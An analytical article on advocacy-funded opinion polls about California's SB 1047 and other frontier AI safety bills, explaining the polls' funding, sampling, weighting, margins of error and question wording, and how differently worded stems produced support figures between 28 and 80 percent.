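# Polls commissioned by advocacy groups on frontier AI safety bills: how to read them and whether they moved lawmakers

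## The bills, the sponsors and the parts of a poll

A frontier AI safety bill requires developers of the most powerful AI models to test them, publish safety protocols and report incidents, and sometimes makes developers liable for harm. Several American state legislatures have taken up such bills since 2023. Groups for and against them have paid for opinion polls and released the results while lawmakers were still deciding. The best-documented case is California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024. Polls commissioned by its supporters found public support of between 59 and 80 percent, while a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent. Understanding this gap requires knowing roughly what the bill did, who paid for the polls and how pollsters construct them.

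### What the bills would require

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered few companies. It applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also applied to anyone who trained such a model further, but only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent less than $10 million on computing was therefore not a developer under the bill, which matters when a poll question describes whom the bill would burden.

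The bill targeted extreme harms, which it called "critical harm": mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that kills many people or does at least $500 million of damage; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime; and anything of comparable gravity. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly audit by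 an outside firm. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through lawsuits. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, that means roughly $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and *SB 1047* (2024), an entry in the news organisation CalMatters' bill tracker, lists it as failed.

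The bill's text also changed during the year. An earlier version, analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, but the final bill has no such division. Amendments proposed in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have started the audits in 2028, not 2026. So a poll from early summer and a poll from September may both describe SB 1047 accurately even if they describe somewhat different versions of it.

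Three other bills come up alongside SB 1047. Wiener introduced SB 294 in September 2023 as a statement of intent, and it outlined the framework that SB 1047 later filled in. His 2025 successor bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, became law and is lighter than SB 1047. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and leaves penalties to the Attorney General. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in 2025, also requires the largest developers to have written safety protocols and report incidents.

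### Who paid

The word "sponsor" has two meanings here. A bill's sponsor in the California legislature is an outside organisation that helps write and promote it, while the legislator who carries the bill is its author. A poll's sponsor is whoever pays for it. Some organisations sponsored both SB 1047 and polls about it.

Senator Wiener's office named three sponsors of the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, described the first as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Economic Security California Action is the state branch of Economic Security Project Action and focuses on corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, responded to the Assembly's vote by complaining that Big Tech had put profit first for decades, in the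 group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). Encode Justice is a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020. Much of the bill's detail came from the sponsors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main general business lobby, opposed the bill and paid for a poll of its own.

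The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polled most often on the subject, did not sponsor any part of the bill. Daniel Colson, a former start-up founder, set it up, and it began publishing polls in 2023. AIPI stated its purpose at the foot of its press releases. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, from September 2024, said that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill the role, channelling how Americans feel about AI in order to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI reasoned that politicians have a motive to support slowing and regulating AI because most voters favour it, and that polling helps AIPI build relationships with politicians as an expert on the subject. It also conceded that AI was less salient than other issues, meaning that it mattered less to people when they decided how to vote.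 A politician can safely ignore a large majority that does not care much about an issue.

A year earlier, AIPI had used nearly the same mission statement in *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, its release for a poll on SB 294 that it ran jointly with Encode Justice. Its website now describes AIPI as an "independent research organization" that polls through outside firms, and Colson separately runs a lobbying nonprofit, the AI Policy Network. The two descriptions are compatible, but a reader who saw only the newer one would miss information relevant to the polls.

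Much of AIPI's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long given to work on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for him. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) list the following sums.

| Organisation | Part in the bills | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|---|
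| AIPI | Published polls | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor of SB 1047 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Parent of the Action Fund | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |
| Encode (formerly Encode Justice) | Sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53 | $50,000 | $516,000 |

These are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may never become grants. AIPI did confirm its 2025 funding in a 2026 fundraising appeal, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*. It reported receiving about $2.3 million over twelve months, most of it from the fund and the rest from individual donors. It planned to spend $3.87 million in 2026, about a quarter of it on polling, research and events. The 2024 round took place in the second half of that year, so it could not have paid for AIPI's first polls and may not have paid for those on SB 1047 either.

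If an AIPI poll and a Center for AI Safety poll both find large majorities, that is weaker confirmation than the same finding from two groups with different backers and different hopes for the bill. A common donor does not make either poll wrong, and nothing suggests that Tallinn influenced any question.

### The parts of a poll

AIPI's September 2024 poll on SB 1047 is a good example because the release included the full wording of the main question and a short note on method. AIPI paid for the poll and wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. A poll normally also has a polling firm, which finds the respondents and runs the interviews, but AIPI did not name one in the release.

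The population is the group that the poll claims to describe, here likely California voters. The SB 294 poll of October 2023 drew on "people in California", a broader group that includes people who never vote, and politicians tend to care more about voters. The sample source is where the pollster found respondents. AIPI used online web panels for both polls. An opt-in web panel is made up of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Unlike a random draw from the voter file, a panel does not give every voter a known chance of selection.

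Pollsters use weighting to correct for differences between the people who answered and the voters they are meant to represent. Suppose college graduates make up 40 percent of likely voters but 60 percent of the people who answered. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.40/0.60, or two-thirds of a person, and each non-graduate as 0.60/0.40, or one and a half. AIPI weighted by education, gender, race, 2020 vote and "survey engagement". Weighting can correct for traits the pollster has measured. If people who join survey panels feel differently about technology than other voters do, and none of the weights account for that, the error remains.

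Weighting also makes the results vary more from sample to sample, because some answers now count for more than others. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance, and dividing the number of interviews by it gives the effective sample size. In the example above the design effect is about 1.17, so 1,000 interviews give about the same precision as 860 unweighted ones.

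Weighting widens the margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50 percent, the usual 95 percent margin is about 0.98/√*n*, or ±3.1 points for AIPI's 1,018 respondents. AIPI reported ±3.5, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 780 and a design effect of 1.3, if weighting explains the whole gap. The 2023 poll had more respondents, 1,105, but was less precise, with a reported margin of ±4.4 and an effective sample of only about 500. Even the reported margins understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample, which a web panel is not, and doesn't account for slanted wording, which can move a result by far more than three or four points.

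The stem is the text a respondent reads before choosing an answer. AIPI's stem was well over a hundred words long. It summarized the bill's main provisions, gave the opponents' case and then the supporters', and ended with "Do you support or oppose this bill?" Pollsters call this a two-sided question. A one-sided stem gives only one side's arguments, and a bare stem gives none.

The answer options in a poll can change a result by twenty points. In the 2023 poll, 63 percent wanted AI companies held liable for harm, 14 percent did not, and almost a quarter took neither side. In the same poll, 68 percent said California should lead in setting rules for AI, and 32 percent preferred to protect the business climate. Those figures add up to 100, so respondents apparently had no way to say they were unsure. Some of the 68 percent probably had no view until they had to choose.

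The topline is the overall result of a question. In the September 2024 poll, it was 62 percent for the bill and 25 percent against. Crosstabs break that result down by party, age or another trait. AIPI reported majorities for the bill in both parties, but each group in a crosstab has fewer respondents than the full poll. A group of 250 has a margin of error of at least ±6 points before any weighting.

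### Advocacy polls, message tests and push polls

An advocacy poll is a survey paid for by a group that wants a particular outcome and decides whether and when to publish the results. Because sponsors can withhold disappointing results, the published advocacy polls on a bill are a selection from those that groups ran, and outsiders cannot tell how selective the sponsors were. All the SB 1047 polls named so far fit this definition, including the Chamber's.

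Critics often call a slanted survey a push poll, but in the strict sense it almost never is one. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, has had a statement on push polls since 2007, and the current version calls them "unethical political telemarketing" disguised as research (AAPOR, 2022). The callers conceal who they are and ask many thousands of people one or a few questions, nearly always harsh ones about a single candidate or issue, because the purpose is to reach voters rather than to collect answers. *Push polls*, from the Insights Association, the market research industry's trade body, cites roughly 500 to 1,000 interviews for a real poll and tens of thousands of calls for a push poll.

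A message test is a real survey that tries out arguments on respondents to see which ones move them. Campaigns routinely run them, often with harsh language, and AAPOR accepts them as legitimate. It lists the typical signs: a firm that identifies itself, more than a few questions, both sides of an issue, demographic questions near the end, a random sample of voters, and between 400 and 1,500 interviews. AIPI's September poll has most of these but, like opt-in web surveys in general, lacks a random sample. AAPOR wrote the list with telephone calls in mind and allows for exceptions. It judges a message test's wording by the same standard as any other poll's: the statements should be true, and the survey should treat respondents fairly.

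The term "push poll" is also misleading about whom an advocacy poll is meant to persuade. AAPOR (2017) described push polling as an attempt "to change rather than measure people's opinions". A thousand respondents to a web survey are too few to matter in a California election, even if the question wording changes their minds. The sponsor tries to persuade legislators, the governor and the press by publishing the result. A sponsor can therefore mislead with an honest survey by testing a description of the bill that no opponent would accept and reporting the result as support for the bill.

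### What to ask of one

The first part of a poll to check is the sample: which population it covers, how respondents were found, which variables were used for weighting, and the effective sample size after the design effect. The second is the full wording of the question, compared with the text of the bill as it stood that week. This comparison is impossible when a release gives only percentages, and the missing wording is itself a reason for doubt. The third is how firmly people hold their answers. Most people had never heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them, and an opinion formed in the half minute it takes to read a question may change after an opposing advertisement, or may never affect a vote.

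The hardest question is what the poll changed, and sponsors have the least reason to ask it sceptically. AIPI told donors in 2026 that it had delivered its results directly to senior policymakers in both parties and that they were well received. A good reception is weak evidence of influence compared with a legislator who voted differently, or an amendment or signature that other pressures on the bill do not explain.

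## Collecting the polls: who was asked and what they answered

Advocacy groups paid for at least seven polls on SB 1047 between May and September 2024. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill, commissioned the earliest, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which put support at 77 percent. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) followed with four. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the July questions in full, and its press release *Poll* announced the early-August results. *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter, reported the late-August figure of 70 percent on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill. AIPI wrote the September poll with Dean Ball.

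The Chamber of Commerce hired the firm Bold Decision to poll Californians on SB 1047. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Economic Security Project Action, the parent group of one of its sponsors, bought a national survey from YouGov. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80 percent wanted him to sign the bill and 78 percent supported it.

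Another poll, with no advocacy group behind it, came from political scientists at the University of Southern California (USC), Cal State Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona, who asked about SB 1047 in a long survey on the November election. USC's *State poll* (2024) found 56.9 percent for the bill and 14.7 percent against. Korte and Gardiner (2024) first reported the poll in *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* on 30 September, the day after the veto, so neither side could cite it while Newsom was deciding.

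The table compares all eight polls. A dash marks a figure missing from the published accounts, and an asterisk marks a figure calculated by subtracting support and opposition from 100.

| Sponsor | Polling firm | Dates in 2024 | Population | Interviews | Mode and language | Margin | Support % | Oppose % | Unsure % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | David Binder Research | 18–22 May | Likely California voters | 800 | Voter file: phone, email, text; English and Spanish | ±3.5 | 77 | – | – |
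| AI Policy Institute | – | 9 July | "California respondents" | 1,000 | Web panels; English | ±5.2 | 59 | 20 | 22 |
| AI Policy Institute | – | 4–5 August | California voters | 1,000 | Online; English | ±4.9 | 65 | 25 | 10* |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | 9–12 August | Likely California voters | 1,005 | Online | ±3.09 | 28 | 46 | 26 (neutral) |
| AI Policy Institute | – | Reported by Gardiner and Korte on 28 August | California voters | – | – | ±4.2 | 70 | – | – |
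| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 11–13 September | Registered voters nationwide | 1,136 | Web panel | – | 78 | – | – |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | – | 13–14 September | Likely California voters | 1,018 | Web panels; English | ±3.5 | 62 | 25 | 13* |
| Cal State Long Beach, with USC and Cal Poly Pomona | The universities | 12–25 September | Likely California voters | 1,685 | – | ±2.4 | 56.9 | 14.7 | 28.4* |

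Neither the Binder summary nor Rosenblatt's memo, which he addressed to "Interested Parties", names the client who paid for it. In both cases, the client had a position on the bill.

### Where the respondents came from

David Binder Research drew its sample from the voter file, the state's list of registered voters, which records who voted in past elections but not how they voted. The firm chose people by their voting history, screened for those likely to vote in November, and reached them by cell phone, landline, email or a text message with a link. Of the seven advocacy polls, this one is the most likely to have sampled real California voters. Low response could still have skewed the sample, since people who answer a stranger's call or click on a stranger's link may be unusual in other ways. The firm reported neither a response rate nor any weighting.

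Opt-in panels give a pollster less information about respondents because it comes from the members themselves. A "likely voter" in a web poll is therefore usually someone who says they will vote. Rosenblatt described the Chamber's respondents as likely voters interviewed online, but did not explain where Bold Decision found them, how it identified likely voters or whether it weighted the answers.

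The group that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled also changed over the summer. Its July results describe the sample as "California respondents" and don't mention registration or voting. The press release on the same poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, calls them "California voters". By September AIPI was polling likely voters. This change could affect the results, because people who follow politics less are less likely to vote and more likely to answer "not sure". In July, 18 percent of college graduates, who vote at higher rates, were unsure, compared with 24 percent of everyone else.

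All of AIPI's polls with published methods were conducted only in English, though many California voters prefer Spanish. The Latino Community Foundation (2024) and the firm BSP Research interviewed 902 Latino voters in California online and by phone, in their choice of English or Spanish. Two charitable foundations paid for the poll. According to Economic Security Project Action, 75 percent of these voters supported SB 1047. In AIPI's July poll, 60 percent of Latino respondents supported it, according to the AI Policy Institute's crosstabs. The two polls asked different questions, so language may explain little of the gap.

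Interviewing only in English would barely change the statewide result. Suppose one likely voter in twenty would take a survey only in Spanish, and these voters backed the bill by 15 points more than other voters did. Leaving them out would lower statewide support by less than a point. English-only interviewing is a real flaw in a poll meant to represent California, but it matters far less here than the choice between surveying likely voters and surveying everyone on a panel. If anything, it understated support for AIPI's side.

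### What a national sample can tell a governor

Economic Security Project Action presented its national result as matching the Binder poll in California. The YouGov question repeated Binder's description of the bill almost word for word, so the similar results, 77 and 78 percent, mainly show that voters elsewhere react to that description much as Californians do. They give little indication of whether either number would hold up with a different description.

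The national figure is less useful to a governor because most of the respondents cannot vote in his state. Californians make up roughly a tenth of the country's voters, so a national sample of 1,136 would include about 110 of them, too few for a margin of error better than ±9 points. The opponents' main warning was that AI companies would leave California, but voters in Ohio could favour the bill without risking their own jobs or tax revenue.

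A national poll still had some relevance to the bill and to Newsom. A cyberattack on a power grid or an engineered pathogen could harm people in other states, so they had an interest in what California required of its AI companies. Newsom could not run for a third term, and Gardiner and Korte described political insiders in Sacramento wondering about his presidential prospects. A governor considering a presidential run would want to know what Democratic primary voters thought and how many of them cared. But the group claimed bipartisan support in its press release without giving a figure for either party.

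### What the margins of error count

The margins of error in the table are hard to compare because some pollsters accounted for weighting and others didn't. The earlier rule of thumb, 0.98/√*n*, gives ±3.1 points for a random sample of 1,000. AIPI reported ±5.2 for its July poll of 1,000 people. If weighting explains the difference, the design effect is (5.2/3.1)², or about 2.8, and the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 355.

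A design effect of 2.8 is large. For a poll weighted on a single trait, the design effect is the sum, over all groups, of each group's squared population share divided by its share of the interviews. It would reach about 2.8 if people who make up half the population supplied only a tenth of the interviews (0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9 ≈ 2.8). AIPI weighted on five variables, so the imbalance was probably spread across several of them, but the July panel must still have looked quite unlike California before weighting.

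*Californians and Their Government* (2024), a survey by the nonpartisan Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), provides a benchmark from the same season. PPIC interviewed people in English and Spanish between 29 August and 9 September, using Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, whose members Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses. PPIC reported a margin of error of ±3.7 points for the 1,071 likely voters and said this figure accounted for weighting.

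| Poll | Interviews | Margin by the plain formula | Margin reported | Implied design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±5.2 | 2.8 | 355 |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.9 | 2.5 | 400 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 | ±3.1 | ±3.5 | 1.3 | 780 |
| PPIC, September | 1,071 | ±3.0 | ±3.7 | 1.5 | 700 |
| David Binder Research, May | 800 | ±3.5 | ±3.5 | 1.0 | 800 |
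| Bold Decision, August | 1,005 | ±3.09 | ±3.09 | 1.0 | 1,005 |
| USC and partners, September | 1,685 | ±2.4 | ±2.4 | 1.0 | 1,685 |

A design effect of exactly 1.0 means the pollster either did not weight the answers or weighted them and ignored the resulting loss of precision. The universities' series is an example of the second practice. In January 2024 USC's *California Elections & Policy Poll* (2024) interviewed extra Asian American, Black and Latino voters. The researchers then matched the sample to the electorate by raking, which adjusts the weights to one trait after another until all of them fit. An oversample like that always makes the statewide estimate less precise. Yet they printed a margin of ±2.6 for 1,416 voters, which is what the formula gives with no adjustment for weighting. Their September margin follows the same formula, so it is probably too small as well. With PPIC's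 design effect, the margins would be about ±3.0 for the September poll, ±3.8 for the Chamber's and ±4.3 for Binder's.

So ranking the polls by their printed margins is misleading. The Chamber's ±3.09 looks much more precise than AIPI's ±5.2 partly because AIPI included a source of error that Bold Decision did not mention. AIPI deserves some credit for including it, but its July poll was still imprecise, and AIPI used it to make claims about groups much smaller than the whole sample.

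### The tech workers in the July poll

AIPI put tech workers in the headline of its July release, reporting that 64 percent of them supported the bill and 17 percent opposed it. Among people who did not work in tech, 58 percent supported it and 20 percent opposed it. The contrast was useful to the bill's supporters because the tech industry was the main source of opposition. On 23 July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, repeated the tech-worker figure on its website in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Senator Wiener's office later claimed that tech workers were more likely than the public to back the bill.

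AIPI's crosstabs do not give the number of tech workers in the sample, but a reader can estimate their share because the overall result is a weighted average of tech workers' answers and everyone else's. The proposal for a new Frontier Model Division was supported by 53 percent of the whole sample, 71 percent of tech workers and 51 percent of the rest, so tech workers made up about (53 − 51)/(71 − 51), or 10 percent, of the sample. Because AIPI rounded each figure, the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. The same calculation on the other questions narrows it to between 8 and 14 percent.

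A sample of 1,000 would include 80 to 140 tech workers. Their margin of error would be ±8 to ±11 points before weighting, and ±14 to ±18 if weighting reduced precision for this group as much as it did for the whole sample. A six-point difference between tech workers and everyone else is therefore too small to show which group liked the bill more. The data better support the weaker claim that tech workers did not reject the bill en masse, though a panel's tech workers may include few of the engineers whose employers were lobbying against it.

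The release also contains mistakes that anyone with the crosstabs could have caught. AIPI wrote that 60 percent of tech workers favoured holding developers liable and 70 percent favoured mandatory testing of large models, but its crosstabs seem to show 73 and 60 percent. The release said support was "even higher" among independents, at 51 percent, but overall support was 59 percent. It gave no figure on the main question for Republicans, the least favourable party group, who supported the bill by 44 to 33. The errors on tech workers look like carelessness, since one figure is too low and the other too high. The omission of Republicans is harder to excuse, because AIPI did quote their figure on a provision they favoured more strongly.

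### Did support grow over the summer?

AIPI's figures rose from 59 percent in July to 65 in early August and 70 in late August, which looks like momentum as the bill approached its final votes. The margin of error on the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For July and early August that is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, so the 6-point rise could be chance. For July and late August it is √(5.2² + 4.2²), or about 6.7 points, and the 11-point rise is well outside it.

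Something had therefore changed by late August, but not necessarily opinion about the bill. Polls can show a trend only if they ask the same question each time. The July and late-August questions opened with the same description, a law requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm. AIPI's early-August release summarised the bill in similar terms but didn't quote the question. In September AIPI and Ball replaced the question, and support was 62 percent, 8 points lower than in late August. That drop is also larger than the combined margin of error of about 5.5 points, so treating the summer rise as a real change in opinion would mean treating the September drop as one too. The new wording and a change in the population polled are simpler explanations for the drop.

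As support rose in early August, the share answering "not sure" fell from 22 percent in July to about 10. That 12-point drop is much clearer than the rise in support, because the combined margin of error is around 5 points. Opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 percent. The drop in "not sure" went almost equally to the two sides, 6 points to supporters and 5 to opponents, although supporters had outnumbered opponents by about three to one in July.

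Among respondents with an opinion, support for SB 1047 was 75 percent in July (59/(59 + 20)), 72 percent in early August and 71 percent in September. Any decline was too small for the polls to detect, given their margins of error. Judging by these polls, Californians who had a view on the bill favoured it by roughly five to two or three to one throughout the summer.

Other answers in the early-August poll suggest that its respondents were more willing to choose a side than July's. Between July and August, support rose by 9 or 10 points for each of four provisions, including emergency shutdown and liability. Only 5 to 9 percent had opposed those provisions in July, so the increase most likely came from the undecided. A month of lobbying over amendments seems unlikely to have raised support for all four by about the same amount. A panel with more engaged members, or a form that made "not sure"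 less prominent, would easily produce that pattern.

The change was larger among Republicans, whose support rose from 44 to 57 percent, while Democratic support went from 71 to 72. But if Republicans made up a quarter of each sample, roughly their share of the state's registered voters, the margin of error on that 13-point rise was about 14 points.

The universities' poll is a useful check on the level of support in AIPI's polls. It found 57 percent support, less than any poll that the bill's supporters had published. But 28 percent of its respondents were undecided, more than twice the share in AIPI's September poll from the same weeks, and only 15 percent were opposed. Among those with an opinion, 79 percent supported the bill, a higher share than in any AIPI poll with a published figure for opposition. AIPI's questions seem to have elicited more opposition as well as more support.

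### The gap that sampling cannot explain

Among those with an opinion in the Chamber's poll, 38 percent supported the bill. Bold Decision began interviewing four days after AIPI finished its early-August poll, and each surveyed about 1,000 Californians online. Support differed by 37 points between the two polls, which had a combined margin of error of roughly 6 points.

The makeup of the sample can't explain the Chamber poll's low support either. Bold Decision polled likely voters, but so did David Binder Research and the universities, who found 77 and 57 percent support. A heavily Republican sample would have lowered support, but 57 percent of Republicans backed the bill in AIPI's early-August poll and 44 percent did in July. Even a sample made up entirely of the Republicans AIPI polled would have shown far more than 28 percent support. Respondents in the two polls had read very different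 descriptions of what SB 1047 would do.

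## Checking the question: how the bill is described and argued

To see how the question stems could produce a 37-point gap, a reader can compare each one with the bill as it stood on the day of the interviews. Five points matter for the comparison: whom the bill covers, what it requires of them, what it costs them, who enforces it, and which provisions the pollster left out.

The full wording of four poll questions on SB 1047 is public. David Binder Research wrote one in May, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) one in July, Bold Decision one for the Chamber of Commerce in August, and YouGov asked the fourth in September. YouGov's question, which appears in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), copied Binder's three sentences almost exactly and added a preface. AIPI and Bold Decision did their interviews when the 3 July version of the bill was current, the California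 Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). YouGov did its interviews after the last amendments, so its wording has to match the final text, which the AI law database AGORA reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Point | The bill, 3 July | Binder, May (reused by YouGov) | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August |
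|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models that cost over $100 million to train, and large retrainings of them | California companies building the "most powerful" systems | Companies that develop "advanced AI" | "Small startup companies" |
| Duties | Write and follow a safety protocol, test, keep the ability to shut down, withhold a model that poses unreasonable risk | Test before release, add reasonable safeguards | Test, take appropriate precautions | Carry out orders from the state |
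| Enforcer | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General | None named | "State bureaucrats" |
| Cost | Up to 10 percent of the training computing cost, 30 percent for repeat violations | Being "held accountable" | Liability for catastrophic harm | Tens of millions of dollars in fines |
| Case for the bill | | Three examples of catastrophe | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None |
| Case against | | None | Lost innovation, red tape, harm to small developers | Lost companies, investment and jobs |

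### Whom the bill covers

Bold Decision's description was the furthest from the text. The July bill already had the $100 million threshold for newly trained models. Garrison Lovely, who covered the poll for The American Prospect in August 2024, pointed out that this was more than the estimated cost of any known model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already complained of "misconception" about the bill, and its first correction was that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, called the claim that the bill applied to start-ups and small businesses potentially the most widespread misrepresentation.

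The July text could have covered a smaller firm in one way. A company that trained a covered model further became a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever they cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much computing would cost about $30 million, and less as prices fell. Opponents had some reason to worry about this. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin for one of the bill's sponsors, lists a permanent $10 million floor among the changes Senator Wiener made three days after Bold Decision finished interviewing. The Chamber's stem was therefore somewhat less wrong about the bill of 9 August than about the bill that passed, though few people would call a firm that spends $30 million on a single round of computing a small start-up.

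Binder's phrase, "the next generation of most powerful AI systems", was much closer. It gave no dollar figure, but the version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in the spring defined coverage by computing power, and Brookings noted that legislators added the cost test later. Binder's one mistake was the phrase "California companies". According to The American Prospect, the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in the state. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would therefore still have had to comply if it kept its Californian customers. The Chamber's poll also omitted this fact, which its respondents especially needed because they had read that companies might leave.

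AIPI had less excuse for omitting the threshold, since the $100 million test was in the bill's text by July. Its respondents read about companies that develop "advanced AI", a phrase that could describe thousands of firms, and then read the opponents' warning that such laws hit small developers hardest. The question gave them no information with which to judge that warning. The omission probably reduced support for the bill somewhat, so AIPI's question was inaccurate here but not slanted towards its own side.

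### Duties, enforcement and fines

Binder's respondents were told that companies would have to test their systems and, if the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, add "reasonable safeguards", which are hard to oppose. The bill went further and prohibited companies from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. That provision is the most likely to bother people who worry about the state blocking new products.

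The wording of AIPI's July question also made the bill sound milder than it was. Respondents read that developers would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Under the July text, starting in 2026, a developer could owe a civil penalty for any violation, even a harmless failure to follow required procedures. The August amendments limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and Brookings reported that the AI company Anthropic had requested this change. AIPI polled on Anthropic's proposal in early August. It reported that 17 percent of respondents agreed the bill should hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69 percent wanted enforcement before any harm. AIPI treated liability after harm as a weakening of the bill in August, although it was the only kind of liability it had mentioned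 to respondents in July.

YouGov's question, by contrast, suggested tougher enforcement than the final bill provided, because its client reused a sentence from May after the bill had changed. Respondents read that a company that failed to test "could be held accountable" by the Attorney General. That was still defensible, but by September a developer that skipped a test faced a fine only if harm or an imminent threat followed.

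Bold Decision told respondents that the bill would create a state regulatory agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The July text did include an agency, a five-member Board of Frontier Models with a Frontier Model Division under it. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, published incident reports, charged fees and issued guidance. But developers would have written their own safety protocols and only had to "consider" the guidance. A court could have ordered a shutdown after a lawsuit, but that is very different from a company carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". The August amendments removed the division and kept the board, so part of the description was out of date when the Chamber publicized its result at the end of the month.

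The Chamber targeted the Frontier Model Division, the least popular of the eight provisions that AIPI's July poll asked about one at a time. AIPI's question said only that the division would oversee compliance, and 53 percent supported it, 13 percent opposed it and 34 percent were unsure. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by four to one, so the idea of a new agency was not enough to produce the 46 percent opposition in the Chamber's poll.

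The fine was the most accurate part of the Chamber's stem, since a repeat violation could cost about $30 million even for a model just over the threshold. But because the penalty is a share of the cost of computing, a developer that trained its own model would have to spend $200 million on training before a first violation could cost it $20 million. When a stem mentions a fine and a type of company, a reader can divide the fine by the penalty rate to find how much the company must have spent on training.

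### What the stems left out

None of the four question stems mentioned whistleblower protections, outside audits, the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, or the rule that large computing providers must identify customers who buy enough capacity to train a covered model. They also omitted CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Economic Security Project Action left CalCompute out of its own poll, even though Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the group with the idea.

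A hundred-word question cannot cover a bill of many thousands of words, and some omissions are harmless. An omission matters when the two sides were fighting over the provision left out. AIPI's eight questions covered testing, shutdown, cybersecurity, liability, cloud customers and CalCompute, and support for each was between 53 and 74 percent. None covered the audits, the fees, the ban on releasing a risky model or the certification that developers had to sign under penalty of perjury. The questions therefore could not show how voters felt about the perjury provision, which was one of the most heated topics of the summer. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings called this a misreading, since perjury requires a knowing lie. Wiener removed the provision in August.

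### The arguments on each side

Binder and YouGov gave respondents no reason to oppose the bill, but the description gave them reasons to support it by listing disruption of the financial system, a shutdown of the power grid and the creation of biological weapons. These examples fit the bill's definition of critical harm reasonably well, but respondents read nothing about how likely these events were or what preventing them might cost.

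Party breakdowns suggest that the arguments missing from Binder's question matter more to Republicans than to Democrats. With Binder's question, 82 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans supported the proposal. With AIPI's two-sided question in July, support was 11 points lower among Democrats, at 71 percent, and 29 points lower among Republicans, at 44 percent. The Republican difference is too large to be chance, even allowing for the small groups. The samples differed too, so the arguments may not explain all of it, but it makes sense that warnings about red tape would matter more to Republicans. If they do, the bipartisan support that Binder described as rare in a polarized climate depended partly on respondents not hearing the arguments that usually divide the parties.

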